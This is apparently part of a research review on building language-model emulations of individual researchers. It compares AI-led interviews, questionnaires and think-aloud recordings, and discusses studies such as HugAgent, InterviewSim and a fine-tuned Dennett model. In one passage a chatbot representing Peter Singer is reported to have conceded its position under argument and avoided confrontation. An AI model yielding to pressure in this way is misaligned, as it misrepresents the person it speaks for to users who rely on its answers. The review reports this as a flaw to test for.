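Deng and colleagues made that comparison in the study of homeowners described earlier. They preregistered it, publishing their plan before they collected the data. They randomly assigned people to one of two spoken interviews about buying windows and doors and about a particular brand. In one, GPT-5.1 asked the questions aloud and followed up on the answers. In the other, people recorded one answer to each of several fixed questions, which listed the same themes the AI interviewer was told to explore. Professional interviewers questioned a third, smaller group, which the team recruited separately. Each condition cost about $5,000.

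| | Fixed questions | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 154 | 139 | 24 |
| Minutes of speech per participant | 4.3 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| Words per participant | 609 | 952 | 1,404 |
| Different customer needs found in 24 interviews | 76 | 112 | 109 |
| Different customer needs found for the whole budget | 188 | 238 | 109 |
| Emulations' accuracy on ratings | 0.742 | 0.743 | not tested |
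| Emulations' agreement on rankings | 0.344 | 0.345 | not tested |

A customer need here is a benefit the person wants, such as confidence that the installers will do a good job. Over the same number of interviews, the AI interviewer uncovered nearly 50% more needs than the fixed questions did, and about as many as the professionals. It also drew out more detail about how people had gone about their purchase. Participants found the two automated formats equally enjoyable.

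People talked for nearly twice as long in the adaptive interview, but this extra material did not help the emulations, which predicted responses to the advertisements equally well with either kind of interview. Deng and colleagues conclude that the gains from interviews come from the topics covered rather than from adapting the questions.

Even interviewing people at all brought only a modest gain. Emulations given only demographics had an accuracy on ratings of 0.726 in the fixed group and 0.731 in the adaptive group. The full emulations also had people's answers to questionnaires on traits such as price consciousness, so some of the improvement may not be due to the interviews.

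To find the causes of the remaining errors, the team compared people's explanations of their responses with the emulations'. Predictions were better when the person's reasons could be traced to something in the interview, and better still when the emulation gave similar reasons. The second finding is partly circular, because a model that predicts the right answer will tend to give similar reasons for it. The emulations also sounded more deliberate than the people. On a scale from 0 for gut reactions to 4 for careful analysis, people's comments on the mailers averaged 1.31 and the emulations' averaged 2.18. This difference may matter less for Adeney, who would answer most questions about treaties analytically anyway.

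Deng and colleagues' study is good evidence that follow-up questions don't automatically improve predictions, and Su and colleagues found no clear advantage for them either. But the AI interviewer in the Deng study used follow-ups to understand people's purchases, and the test was about advertisements that nobody had mentioned. An interviewer who knows which questions the emulation will face could aim the follow-ups at those, but neither study tested this.

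### Whether an AI can conduct the interview

An AI interviewer can question Adeney whenever she has a free half-hour, and it costs about a fifth as much as a professional interviewer. In *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025), trained sociologists graded transcripts of AI-led text-chat interviews and judged them comparable to what an average human expert could have achieved under the same constraints. People the AI interviewed about what gives life meaning wrote 142% more words than others did in open text boxes.

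Geiecke and Jaravel also describe two earlier studies. Cuevas and colleagues compared an adaptive AI interviewer with one that always asked the same follow-ups. People were more satisfied with the adaptive interviewer but did not give it richer answers. Chopra and Haaland interviewed people about investing in the stock market, and what people said predicted their choices on the same subject in a survey eight months later.

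Human interviewers still seem better at engaging people emotionally. In Deng and colleagues' recordings, people sounded more positive, energetic and assertive when they spoke to a person. *MimiTalk* (2025) tested a system with two AI agents and found that AI interviews were better at eliciting technical insights and candid views on sensitive topics, while human interviews captured more cultural and emotional nuance. An interview about governance mostly needs technical insights and candid views. A colleague whom Adeney trusts may be a better choice for hearing the story of a project that failed.

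### Dividing a researcher's hours

If Adeney can rate a hundred statements in an hour or discuss a dozen topics, each topic has to help the emulation as much as about eight ratings for an interview to be as useful as a questionnaire. That is plausible when she gives a reason that applies to many questions, such as her distrust of training compute, but unlikely when she spends five minutes explaining a view that most of her colleagues share. Nobody has measured this trade-off for researchers, and the studies of the public suggest that either method could be better.

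Deng and colleagues' adaptive interviews were best at bringing up things nobody had thought to ask about, and a questionnaire can then measure those things quickly, so it makes sense to begin with an interview. In the first hour, an AI interviewer could take Adeney through a fixed list of a dozen topics missing from her papers, so that an early misunderstanding doesn't determine everything that follows. Within each topic, it could follow up on anything unexpected.

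The developer would then write a questionnaire of about a hundred items, based on what she said and on the questions her colleagues expect to ask the emulation. She would fill it in during the second hour, and several colleagues would fill it in too. Their answers would supply the item means that are missing for technical questions. The developer should keep about twenty of her answers out of the prompt and use them to test the emulation.

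The interviewer would spend the third hour on the answers where Adeney differs most from her colleagues. Adaptive questioning is most likely to help here, because the interviewer already knows where the emulation is likely to go wrong and has time for only a few questions on each point. It could ask why she disagrees, which related proposals she would reject for the same reason, and what evidence would change her mind.

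The last hour should come a few weeks later. Adeney would first answer the held-out questions again, along with some of the others, so that the developer can compare how closely the emulation matches her answers with how closely she matches her own earlier ones. She could spend the rest of the time on questions that colleagues have asked the emulation in the meantime, answering each before she sees its reply. Those questions best reflect how the emulation is actually used, and her answers would show which topics need another interview.

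## Recording people as they reason aloud

Questionnaires and interviews collect Adeney's opinions and the reasons she can give for them. A think-aloud records her reasoning while she is still working through a problem. A colleague who shows her emulation a half-finished experiment may care less about her existing opinions than about what she would check first and when she would give up.

### Reporting thoughts without explaining them

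Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, based the method on a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and new ones push out old ones. Only some of them reach long-term memory, because storing a new item takes eight to ten seconds. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head briefly holds 315, the product of 7 and 45, and can say it aloud. An hour later they may remember only the answer, 765, and have to infer the steps from what they know about multiplication. On this account, the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments gave wrong reasons because the questions concerned things they had never attended to.

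The same account explains why a simple yes is weak evidence. Adeney could say yes to "Did you think about who could refuse an inspection?" without remembering anything. If she mentions it unprompted, she must have thought about it.

The instruction is to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without describing or explaining it to anyone. Many people find this hard, so in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon recommend warming up with a multiplication problem such as 24 × 36. Someone doing it properly speaks in fragments they wouldn't use with a listener, such as "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four".

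People think differently when they have to explain their reasoning. They must put compressed thoughts into sentences, supply context and correct anything unclear, which favours orderly methods that are easy to describe. They may also look for the option they can best justify instead of the best one. Explaining often improves performance. For example, students prompted to explain a text to themselves understood it better than a control group. But a recording of Adeney explaining her work would make her emulation more systematic than she is.

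An audience has a similar effect, because people withhold many of their thoughts when others are listening. If Adeney thinks aloud about a colleague's draft and expects the colleague to hear the recording, she probably won't mention that she doesn't trust his earlier results. Anonymous drafts would make it easier for her to be frank.

### Whether talking changes the work

*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best of 94 studies. It found no effect on performance when people only voiced their thoughts, and better performance when they also had to explain them. One of the meta-analysis's authors had helped to develop the think-aloud method, but other researchers have mostly accepted the result.

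Thinking aloud does affect performance on some tasks. Older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a test of abstract patterns, while younger adults gained nothing, and nobody knows why. Some studies have also found that talking hinders people on insight problems, where the solution tends to arrive all at once. Research sometimes depends on such insights, so an average effect of zero across many tasks is only partly reassuring.

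Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, tested the effect of thinking aloud with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. They had 640 people think aloud while playing and 60 others play without that instruction. Each person got ten problems and up to three minutes for each. On the same problems, those thinking aloud solved 49% and the others 53%, a difference that could be chance. Thinking aloud made people about 6% slower (125 seconds per problem compared with 118). That is less than the 10–20% that Nanda estimated for narrating research, although the three-minute limit will have hidden some of the delay. The same problems were hard for both groups.

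### Turning a transcript into a graph

Researchers used to code such recordings by hand, which limited most studies to a handful of people. Wurgaft and colleagues automated the work. A speech recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a short program that draws a graph of the player's search. Each node of the graph is a set of numbers still available, and each edge is an operation the player considered. If the player names numbers to aim for, the graph also includes that subgoal as an edge running backwards from 24. Another program checked the arithmetic and returned any errors to the model for correction, up to five times.

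Suppose the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 13, and a player says the words in the left-hand column of this invented example.

| Player's words | Addition to the graph |
|---|---|
| "Thirteen and seven, twenty." | Edge from {4, 5, 7, 13} to {4, 5, 20} |
| "And five, twenty-five." | Edge from {4, 5, 20} to {4, 25} |
| "Only a four left. No." | None, and the branch ends |
| "Three times eight?" | Backward edge from {24} to {3, 8} |
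| "Seven minus four is three." | Edge from {4, 5, 7, 13} to {3, 5, 13} |
| "Thirteen minus five, eight." | Edge from {3, 5, 13} to {3, 8} |
| "Yes." | Edge from {3, 8} to {24} |

The graph shows the abandoned branch and the working backwards from 24, which don't appear in the player's final answer, (7 − 4) × (13 − 5). But the graph leaves out why the player gave up on 25 and 4, and what made them think of three times eight. It also can't represent a remark such as "there must be some multiplication in this".

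To check the coding, two members of the team drew graphs for 50 transcripts themselves. They measured disagreement as the number of nodes and edges that had to change to turn one graph into another. All seven language models agreed with the humans less than the humans agreed with each other, but for the best three the ranges overlapped substantially. The best model coded all 4,947 usable transcripts in under two hours for $74, while the same job would have taken 816 hours at the human coders' pace.

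Players searched in fairly similar ways, sharing sequences of two or three moves far more often than a program making random moves would. But 58% of them never set a subgoal. Players solved 65% of the problems on which they set one subgoal and 53% of those on which they set none, though this gap shrank or disappeared when other models did the coding. Some players also never thought of dividing on problems that require it. Players solved only 20% of these problems, compared with 59% of the rest, and 47% of those who failed one had not tried division on it.

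The recordings contain information that answers lack. For example, someone who tries dividing and fails looks the same on a score sheet as someone who never thought of dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues used this information to describe people in general. They did not report whether someone who works backwards on one problem tends to do so on the next, and a recording helps to predict what a particular person will do only if such habits are stable.

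### What people leave unspoken

Software reminded the players to talk whenever they had said too little for 20 seconds. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the game.

Ericsson and Simon's model of memory explains much of what is missing from these recordings. Steps that have become automatic through practice bypass short-term memory, and recognition takes about a tenth of a second and leaves only its result. People have to translate mental images into words, and they stop doing so when the task becomes demanding, so they may fall silent at the most interesting moments. If Adeney glances at a plot and says "that's an artefact", the recording has her verdict but not the cue that prompted it. The interviewer can ask about the cue as soon as she finishes, while she still remembers some of it.

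Experts do voice a good deal of planning and evaluation in the right conditions. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess masters positions from games they didn't know and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. Later research found that success on this task correlates closely with tournament strength, so it measures real skill. The surgeons who left out so many decisions were describing an operation they knew well. Adeney should therefore work on problems from her own field that she hasn't seen before.

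### HugAgent

Of the published tests, *HugAgent* comes closest to the forum proposal to train models on recorded reasoning. In its interviews, people explained their opinions on healthcare, surveillance and zoning to a chatbot. Li and colleagues call these interviews think-alouds, but they do not meet Ericsson and Simon's definition. The results are better evidence about interviews than about recordings of people at work.

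Of more than 120 participants, 54 remained after quality checks. On each topic, participants rated their position from 1 to 10 and the importance of several reasons from 1 to 5, then rated them again assuming some fact had changed. The chatbot collected 8 to 20 answers per interview. It kept a running map of which factors the person thought affected which others, and used it to choose follow-up questions.

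Models had to infer what people currently believed and predict their ratings after a new fact. A predicted rating counted as correct if it was within one point of the person's actual rating on the five-point scale, or within two on the ten-point scale. As a benchmark, 13 people answered again after two weeks.

| | Present belief | Rating after a new fact | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People repeating their own answers | 84.8% | 85.7% | 88.9% |
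| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the interview | 76.0% | 68.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.1 with the interview | 73.4% | 67.1% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o with the interview | 74.7% | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% | not given |
| Majority answer | 65.8% | 58.2% | 17.9% |
| Random guess | 51.9% | 43.1% | 46.7% |

GPT-4o scored 16 points higher on present beliefs and 23 points higher on ratings after a new fact when it had the interview than when it had only demographics. These gains probably overstate how much the interview helps, because GPT-4o with only demographics did worse than the majority answer on both tasks, and worse than guessing on the second. The majority answer is a fairer baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed about 54% of the gap between the majority answer and people's own consistency on present beliefs, and 38% on ratings after a new fact.

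Those gains came from the individual's own words. With a different person's interview on the same topic, GPT-4o's accuracy on the second task fell to 39.3%, about the same as with no interview.

Most errors about the direction of change came from wrongly predicting whether people would change their minds at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49% of the time, but it correctly predicted which way a view would move 89% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the models as averse to change. An emulation of Adeney could easily keep opposing compute caps after a result that would have changed her mind.

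Giving the model a person's whole interview instead of five answers raised its accuracy on present beliefs by 5.2 points, although that gain is uncertain. It made almost no difference to predictions after a new fact, and for 43% of the combinations of person and topic, accuracy was identical at every transcript length. On two of the three topics, longer transcripts made the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

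A few answers mattered much more than the others. Removing or moving them hurt predictions more than replacing later, less informative answers with unrelated text. They are hard to find automatically. A system that kept only the five answers most similar to the question scored 51.9% on ratings after a new fact, which is worse than always guessing the majority answer, so similar wording is evidently a poor guide to which remark was decisive. Adeney could spend ten minutes after a session marking the moments that settled the matter for her.

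### Why imitations come out too tidy

An emulation could also use recordings to reproduce the way Adeney reasons, including her false starts. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested whether models can continue someone's spoken reasoning. They used 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and produce the student's next remark, giving it either the previous remark alone or that remark plus the problem, the student's recent inputs and the tutor's feedback.

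The model's remarks were longer and more polished than the students'. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay everything out step by step, and then more or less solved the problem. The team measured how close in meaning each remark was to what came before it, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The model's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' with the short context and 0.44 higher with the long one. The longer context only slightly increased their similarity to what the students actually said next, from 0.16 to 0.19.

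GPT-4.1 also overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the steps right, but its estimates of their chance of success averaged 69% with the short context and 83% with the long one. The estimates barely distinguished the steps the students got right from those they got wrong.

Mistakes show up differently in human and model reasoning as well. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 human think-alouds with 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models. When people went wrong, they became less coherent and commented more on what they did and didn't know, whereas the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent. A colleague who knows Adeney can hear when she is out of her depth, but probably couldn't tell when her emulation is.

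An emulation that reads the start of one of Adeney's investigations will therefore tend to finish it neatly. If a developer tells it to include false starts, it will write some, but they will probably be wrong turns that anyone might take. Adeney's own would depend on which methods have worked for her before. The chemistry study is not conclusive about this, since its prompts were very short and the model never saw the student's work on other problems. The paper suggests fine-tuning on real think-alouds but doesn't test it. With only a few hours of Adeney's speech, a developer would probably do better to put several complete sessions in the prompt as examples.

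Tidiness matters a great deal if colleagues want to know how long she would have pursued a bad idea or whether she would have noticed the flaw, but less if they only want her verdict.

### Whether recordings improve predictions of the same person

No published study appears to have shown that recordings of a person thinking aloud help a language model emulate that person on new problems. Two studies address similar questions.

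The more encouraging one is Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, in which 72 people thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, using either earlier choices alone or those choices and the transcripts. With transcripts, the programs predicted ten further choices significantly better on average, and did better for 43 of the 72 people. The best program also had a different structure for 50 people. For example, programs that first worked out an overall value for each gamble replaced many that had compared the two gambles directly.

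This is evidence that someone's speech contains information about their later choices that their earlier choices lack. But the later choices were more gambles of the same kind, and the predictions came from small programs that can only predict such choices. The team also used those ten choices to select the best program, which inflates the scores in both conditions. Adding speech did not improve the predictions for 29 people.

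*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit from using people's reasons. A browser extension logged what people did while shopping on Amazon and occasionally asked them why they had just done something. Models then predicted each shopper's next action. Removing the reasons lowered GPT-4.1's rate of exactly correct predictions from 22.1% to 21.3% and Claude's slightly, but slightly raised DeepSeek-R1's and Llama's. The reasons did help GPT-4.1 predict the type of action and whether a visit would end in a purchase. The test was weak because shoppers gave reasons for fewer than 4% of their actions, and those reasons were explanations given afterwards on request rather than thoughts spoken aloud as they shopped.

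### What a recording could add to Adeney's stated views

Suppose Adeney thinks aloud about the draft clause on inspecting data centres. She first asks who could refuse entry. Then she considers metering electricity, but drops the idea because a company could move the work abroad. She stops when she finds a loophole that she thinks any lawyer would spot. If an interviewer had asked only for her opinion of the clause, she might have mentioned the loophole and left out the steps before it.

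The option she rejects is probably the most useful part. She states it outright, it would never appear in a paper, and her reason for rejecting it also applies to compute caps. A developer can easily check whether the emulation rejects the same options on other tasks.

The order in which she considers things is harder to interpret. She may have started with refusal because she always looks first for who can block a plan, or because refusal was in the first paragraph. An interviewer would need to give her several tasks with different layouts to distinguish her habits from the effects of the layout.

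The researcher's rule for when to stop is even harder to record, because people seldom say why they are satisfied. The developer would have to infer the rule from how many sessions end, and a time limit would cut some of them off before she chose to stop. The interviewer can ask her why she stopped, but she would then be explaining her reasoning afterward instead of reasoning aloud.

Thinking aloud was a slow way to get facts from experts, so an hour of it is a poor use of the researcher's time for questions that need only an opinion. The method makes more sense if colleagues will give the emulation unfinished work and ask what to do next.

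A developer could test that use. Adeney would think aloud through eight fifteen-minute tasks, and the developer would hold back three. One emulation would get her final answers on the other five, a second would also get short explanations she wrote afterwards, and a third would get the answers and the transcripts. A fourth would get her answers with a colleague's transcripts, to check whether any benefit comes from Adeney's own reasoning. Each would then predict what she checked first, what she rejected and what she concluded on the remaining three. Three tasks from one person would be too few to settle the question, but the same test with twenty researchers would take forty hours of their time and could show whether recordings are worth collecting.

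## Tests on real researchers and public thinkers

Most people studied so far were members of the public. A few teams have tried to emulate researchers, philosophers and other people known for their ideas. They mostly used existing papers, books and interviews, so they did not test targeted interviews directly. But their results show how well a model emulates someone with a large corpus when the subject is new.

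### From a researcher's old topics to a new one

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* reports the test closest to Adeney's situation. Gu, Liu and colleagues collected first-author papers by 217 AI researchers and sorted each person's papers by topic. They used the papers on older topics as the researcher's history and held back those on the most recent topic, which were typically about two years newer. The main experiments covered 100 of the researchers, whose papers ten PhD students had annotated by hand.

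Suppose Adeney eventually writes a paper on verifying treaties, and it is one of the papers held back. A model reads a description of the problem and writes its own approach and solution. A second model, GPT-5-nano, gives the result six scores from 1 to 5. One measures similarity to what Adeney proposed. The other five measure consistency with her basic assumptions, her preferences when methods involve trade-offs, the structure of her arguments, her vocabulary, and her avoidance of methods she has criticised.

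The team varied what the model saw besides the problem. GPT-5.1 scored as follows, with the five consistency scores averaged.

| What GPT-5.1 saw besides the problem | Similarity to the real proposal | Consistency with the author's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.64 | 4.18 |
| Another author's papers | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| The author's papers on older topics | 3.62 | 4.22 |
| The author's other papers on the new topic | 3.72 | 4.40 |
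| The real motivation and core idea of the held-back paper | 3.99 | 4.50 |

GPT-5.1 scored 4.18 for consistency with authors it had no information about. The judge evidently gave high marks to any competent proposal, so most of the score has little to do with the individual author.

The author's older papers raised consistency by only 0.05 and made the proposals very slightly less similar to the real one. Similarity also fell for the other three models in the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 and two small open models. Gu and colleagues argue that models respond to an author's identity, because all four did better with the right author's papers than with a stranger's. But most of that difference comes from the stranger's papers, which made the proposals worse than having no papers did.

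Papers on the new topic raised GPT-5.1's consistency by 0.18 more than the older papers did, and the average for the four models by 0.33 more. The two small models gained more than twice as much as GPT-5.1, which had less room to improve. GPT-5.1's consistency reached only 4.50 even when the prompt included the author's real motivation and core idea.

Three PhD students also rated 100 of GPT-5.1's proposals in each of two conditions, one for every researcher.

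| Rating | With papers on older topics | With papers on the new topic |
|---|---|---|
| No relation to the author's thinking | 9% | 3% |
| Simple imitation of earlier research | 51% | 26% |
| Failed attempt to reproduce the author's thinking | 38% | 67% |
| Successful transfer of the author's thinking | 2% | 4% |

When given only the older papers, GPT-5.1 usually borrowed a technique or an experimental set-up from them. For Adeney, it might propose verifying a treaty with the probing method she uses on neural networks. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and they were judging other people's thinking from published papers.

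The success rates of 2% and 4% may also understate how well models can imitate a researcher, because the standard prompt contained no instruction to imitate anyone. It described the model as a brilliant researcher and offered the earlier papers as possible inspiration. Gu and colleagues also tried a longer procedure in which a model drafted a proposal, looked up the author's past work and rewrote the draft to fit a profile of the author. With one small model, Qwen3-8B, this raised consistency from 3.56 to 3.97, almost as high as providing papers on the new topic did. Some improvement was to be expected, since the profile listed the same five qualities that the judge scored. That overlap less easily explains why similarity to the real proposal also rose, from 3.33 to 3.64. The other small model improved less.

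### Why a paper on the topic is not an interview

The model made the 0.33-point gain after receiving finished papers from the same line of research as the one it had to predict. Researchers often reuse a method from one paper in the next, so the model could score well by copying it. Gu and colleagues describe this condition as a test of "in-domain behavioral leakage". An interview that Adeney gives before she has worked on treaties can't contain a method she hasn't invented yet, so the gain isn't a good estimate of the value of asking her about treaties.

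An interview could also help more than a paper, since the researcher can mention the options she rejected and how confident she is. The model saw passages from only two papers at a time, much less than an hour of conversation. The experiment can't show which effect is larger. The AI judge's ratings are also uncertain, because a proposal that shares terms and techniques with her other papers may look consistent with her thinking even if she would have approached this problem differently.

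A direct test would need researchers who are about to start on a new topic. An interviewer would first question each of them for an hour, and the team would then wait for the papers. The team could compare proposals based on the interview with proposals based on older papers or on an equally long interview about something else. The researchers could rank the proposals without knowing what each was based on.

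*MirrorMind* tests models partly without a judge. Besides asking whether a scientist had worked on a given concept, it gave models the scientist's recent papers and ten summaries, and asked which summary described the scientist's next paper. Two models without any further material chose correctly 37% and 42% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same models reached 49% and 52% with a system that retrieved passages from the scientist's publications, summarised how the scientist's interests had changed and mapped the concepts they used.

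This gain, on a question with a definite answer, suggests that a publication record contains information about a scientist's next step. But recognising the next paper among ten is much easier than proposing it. A scientist's next paper is also often about the same topic as the last one, so the result is better evidence that scientists continue their existing work than of what they would do in a field they had never written about.

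### A model of Daniel Dennett

In an older experiment, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, who wrote about minds, free will and evolution. They asked Dennett ten new philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without discarding the bad ones. Participants then saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

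Someone guessing at random would pick Dennett's own answer over the model's 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked it 51% of the time, though the team had expected 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and 98 ordinary research participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose at least one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

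GPT-3 is now a very old model, and current ones would probably be harder to tell from Dennett. One question in the experiment still shows what this kind of test can miss. The question was whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, recalls that 11 of the 25 experts chose an answer in which the model said that some robots already have beliefs. Only five chose Dennett's answer, that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents.

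For most of his career, Dennett was famous for arguing that anything has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a good way to predict what it does, and he counted chess computers among his examples. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but his later writing was a small part of the corpus. The model's answer fitted most of his books, so the experts who knew those books had good reason to choose it.

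Experts who try to pick out Dennett's answer can only compare each answer with what they already believe he thinks, so an emulation can pass by repeating a view he has abandoned. On a subject he never wrote about, they would have even less to compare answers with, and might accept any that sounded like him. If Adeney's co-authors have never discussed treaties with her, they may well prefer the usual answer about verification to her real one.

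An emulation can also fail the test while getting the person's position right. Schwitzgebel thinks the model captured Dennett's content better than his style and lacked his wit, so some experts may have identified Dennett by his prose even when the model had taken the same position. A better way to check whether an emulation has someone's view right is to ignore the prose and compare whether each answer is yes or no, how confident it is, and the reason for it. Comparing the model's four answers with one another also helps, because a colleague who asks Adeney's emulation a question will usually see only one answer and would want to know if the next three would have contradicted it.

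A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay suggested giving recent writing more weight in training. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that weighting a small amount of text too heavily could make the results strange or unstable. The problem is less serious if the text goes in the prompt, where a developer can put a dated interview first and tell the model to prefer it to older papers.

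The essay also reports an argument by Bhavya Sharma, a student who built a replica of Schwitzgebel, that replicas face a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A replica that keeps strictly to the corpus can do little more than quote it, while one that strays too far becomes random or generic. An interview on a missing topic eases this trade-off by giving the emulation more of the person's own statements to draw on.

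### Asking the philosopher afterwards

Another philosopher, Peter Singer, has a public chatbot that represents him. In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose (2025) describes developing it with Singer and testing prototypes with him and their colleagues. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry (2025) interviewed the chatbot and then asked Singer what he thought of its answers.

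Häyry, a philosopher who knows Singer, asked the chatbot whether scientists should stop exposing millimetre-long laboratory roundworms to smells they try to avoid, if the worms meet some of the criteria for sentience. The chatbot first replied that the harm was negligible and the potential benefit of the research huge. Häyry then argued for precaution because nobody can be certain that the worms feel nothing, and the chatbot's answers gradually moved towards his position.

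Singer found most of the answers close to his own views, though he and Häyry both noticed that the answers tended to avoid confrontation. Singer rejected the concession about worms. He argued that farting in public is legal, so it would be odd to ban exposing roundworms to bad smells, and that science could not progress without trade-offs.

This was a single informal conversation, and Singer read the chatbot's answers before giving his own. The choice blindness experiments suggest that he may have accepted some answers he would not have given himself. His objection is more informative. The chatbot's first answer was close to his view, but it went wrong when someone argued with it. Colleagues will also argue with Adeney's emulation, and they may think they have persuaded her. To prepare for this, an interviewer can put the strongest objections to her and record which ones change her mind.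 The developer should then withhold some of these exchanges from the emulation and use them to test whether it keeps its answers where she kept hers.

Häyry wonders whether the chatbot might be right in another sense, if Singer's published work points towards more caution than Singer now accepts. Something similar happened with Dennett and the robots. Someone studying a philosopher's work might prefer the answer that best fits the books. Adeney's colleagues want to know what she would say today, so her latest answer should take priority, although they may also want to know that it conflicts with her papers.

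These errors matter because people may act on an emulation's answers. In a case study for *DeepConnect*, an environmental engineer needed a partner who could design an automatic control system. The engineer rehearsed conversations with simulations of three researchers and chose the researcher whose simulated replies seemed most relevant. If those replies had been generic, the engineer could easily have picked the wrong person.

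### Archived interviews with public figures

Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (*InterviewSim*, 2026) ran a much larger test of emulations built from interviews. They gathered 23,536 transcripts of interviews with 1,000 public figures, including musicians, athletes, business people and scientists. The recordings totaled 11,464 hours, about eleven and a half per person, and yielded 671,424 question-answer pairs. The researchers took the held-out questions from the most recent 20% of each person's interviews.

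The main comparison covered 100 people with especially long records and 30,355 held-out questions. GPT-4.1 answered as each person, with different material in each condition. Three AI judges rated the similarity of its answers to the real ones from 1 to 5. They also checked whether its answers contradicted known facts about the person, and compared Big Five personality profiles inferred from the real and simulated answers. A multiple-choice test of facts from the interviews was scored without judges. The table gives the average of the three judges' results.

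| What GPT-4.1 had | Similarity of content | Answers with contradictions | Personality match | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 2.69 | 14.4% | 74.1% | 85.9% |
| A long extract from Wikipedia | 2.75 | 13.6% | 74.3% | 85.9% |
| 100 answers in order of date | 2.85 | 12.0% | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| 1,000 answers in order of date | 2.94 | 9.5% | 71.9% | 89.3% |
| The 100 answers to the most similar questions | 3.02 | 11.2% | 79.3% | 87.7% |
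| 50 similar and 50 recent answers | 3.03 | 10.9% | 78.5% | 87.5% |

Selecting the most relevant answers gave better content and a closer personality match, but including 1,000 answers reduced contradictions and improved factual recall. Adding recent answers to the relevant ones made little difference.

Relevance mattered more than quantity. One judge, GPT-4o, gave a similarity score of 3.46 when the system used ten answers to similar questions, 3.38 when it used 100 random answers, and 3.27 when it had only the name. Each question and answer took about a minute, so about ten minutes of relevant material raised the score more than about 100 minutes of random material. This agrees with the statistical argument for asking about the topic. But the system chose its ten answers separately for each question from more than a thousand, and no interviewer can foresee every question that colleagues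 will ask.

Li and colleagues also looked at the quarter of held-out questions that least resembled anything in the person's earlier interviews. Relevant earlier answers still improved content and factual recall on these questions, but the judges disagreed about contradictions, with two finding fewer and one finding slightly more. Some of these questions could still concern a part of the person's life that the interviews had covered, even if the wording was new.

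The model already has a great deal of information about celebrities. Given only a name, it scored 86% on the multiple-choice test. Across all 1,000 people, most of whom had shorter interview records, the rate of contradictions was roughly 27% to 40% higher than among the 100. Li and colleagues attribute this to the shorter records. But the rate was also higher in the larger group when the model was given only a name or a Wikipedia profile, so a likelier cause is that the model has less information about less famous people. It will have even less about most researchers. An interview with Adeney might therefore add more than these figures suggest, but the model would be less accurate to begin with.

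The questions also differ from those that colleagues would ask a researcher. About 61% were about the person's life story and career, and 28% were about motives and values. Fewer than 3.5% of answers about motives and values contained a contradiction, compared with 16% to 23% of answers about identity, such as a person's background and roles. The lower rate does not show that the model was good at opinions, because the judges counted only direct clashes with a summary of known facts. A bland opinion the person had never expressed would usually pass. For example, Adeney's emulation could give the field's standard answer on treaties without contradicting anything in her file.

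The judges were reliable only about large differences. When GPT-4o's scores for two answers were one point apart, human annotators, who could also choose a tie, agreed with its preference 46% of the time. Agreement was 94% when the scores were three points apart. Averages over thousands of questions can still show a small improvement, but a one-point difference on a single answer from Adeney's emulation would mean little.

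So far, putting interviews in the prompt looks better than fine-tuning on them. The team trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B on each of the 100 people's answers and compared it with the same model given 100 answers in its prompt. Fine-tuning improved the personality match from 74.8% to 77.8% and the multiple-choice score from 75.4% to 79.0%, but contradictions rose from 13.8% to 16.6% and similarity of content fell from 2.73 to 2.44. A single model trained on all 1,000 people did worse than the separate versions on all four measures. Gu and colleagues found something similar with researchers' papers. Separate training for each researcher hardly changed consistency with the author's thinking, and joint training brought the wording closer to the real papers but reduced consistency. All of these models were small, so larger ones might retain more.

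### Specialists who answer the same survey again

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) comes closer to questioning experts in order to emulate them. It used language models to simulate individual chief financial officers and compared the predictions with the real executives' survey answers. The predictions tracked individual executives as well as the group's average mood from quarter to quarter. Once the model's prediction was known, an executive's previous answer gave no further help in predicting their optimism about their own firm.

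The simulations worked best when the model had the executive's answers to earlier surveys, and they only weakly predicted the answers of people responding for the first time. An executive's earlier answers were evidently much more useful to the model than their job and company. When someone asks Adeney's emulation about treaties, it is like a simulation of a first-time respondent, no matter how many papers she has written about interpretability.

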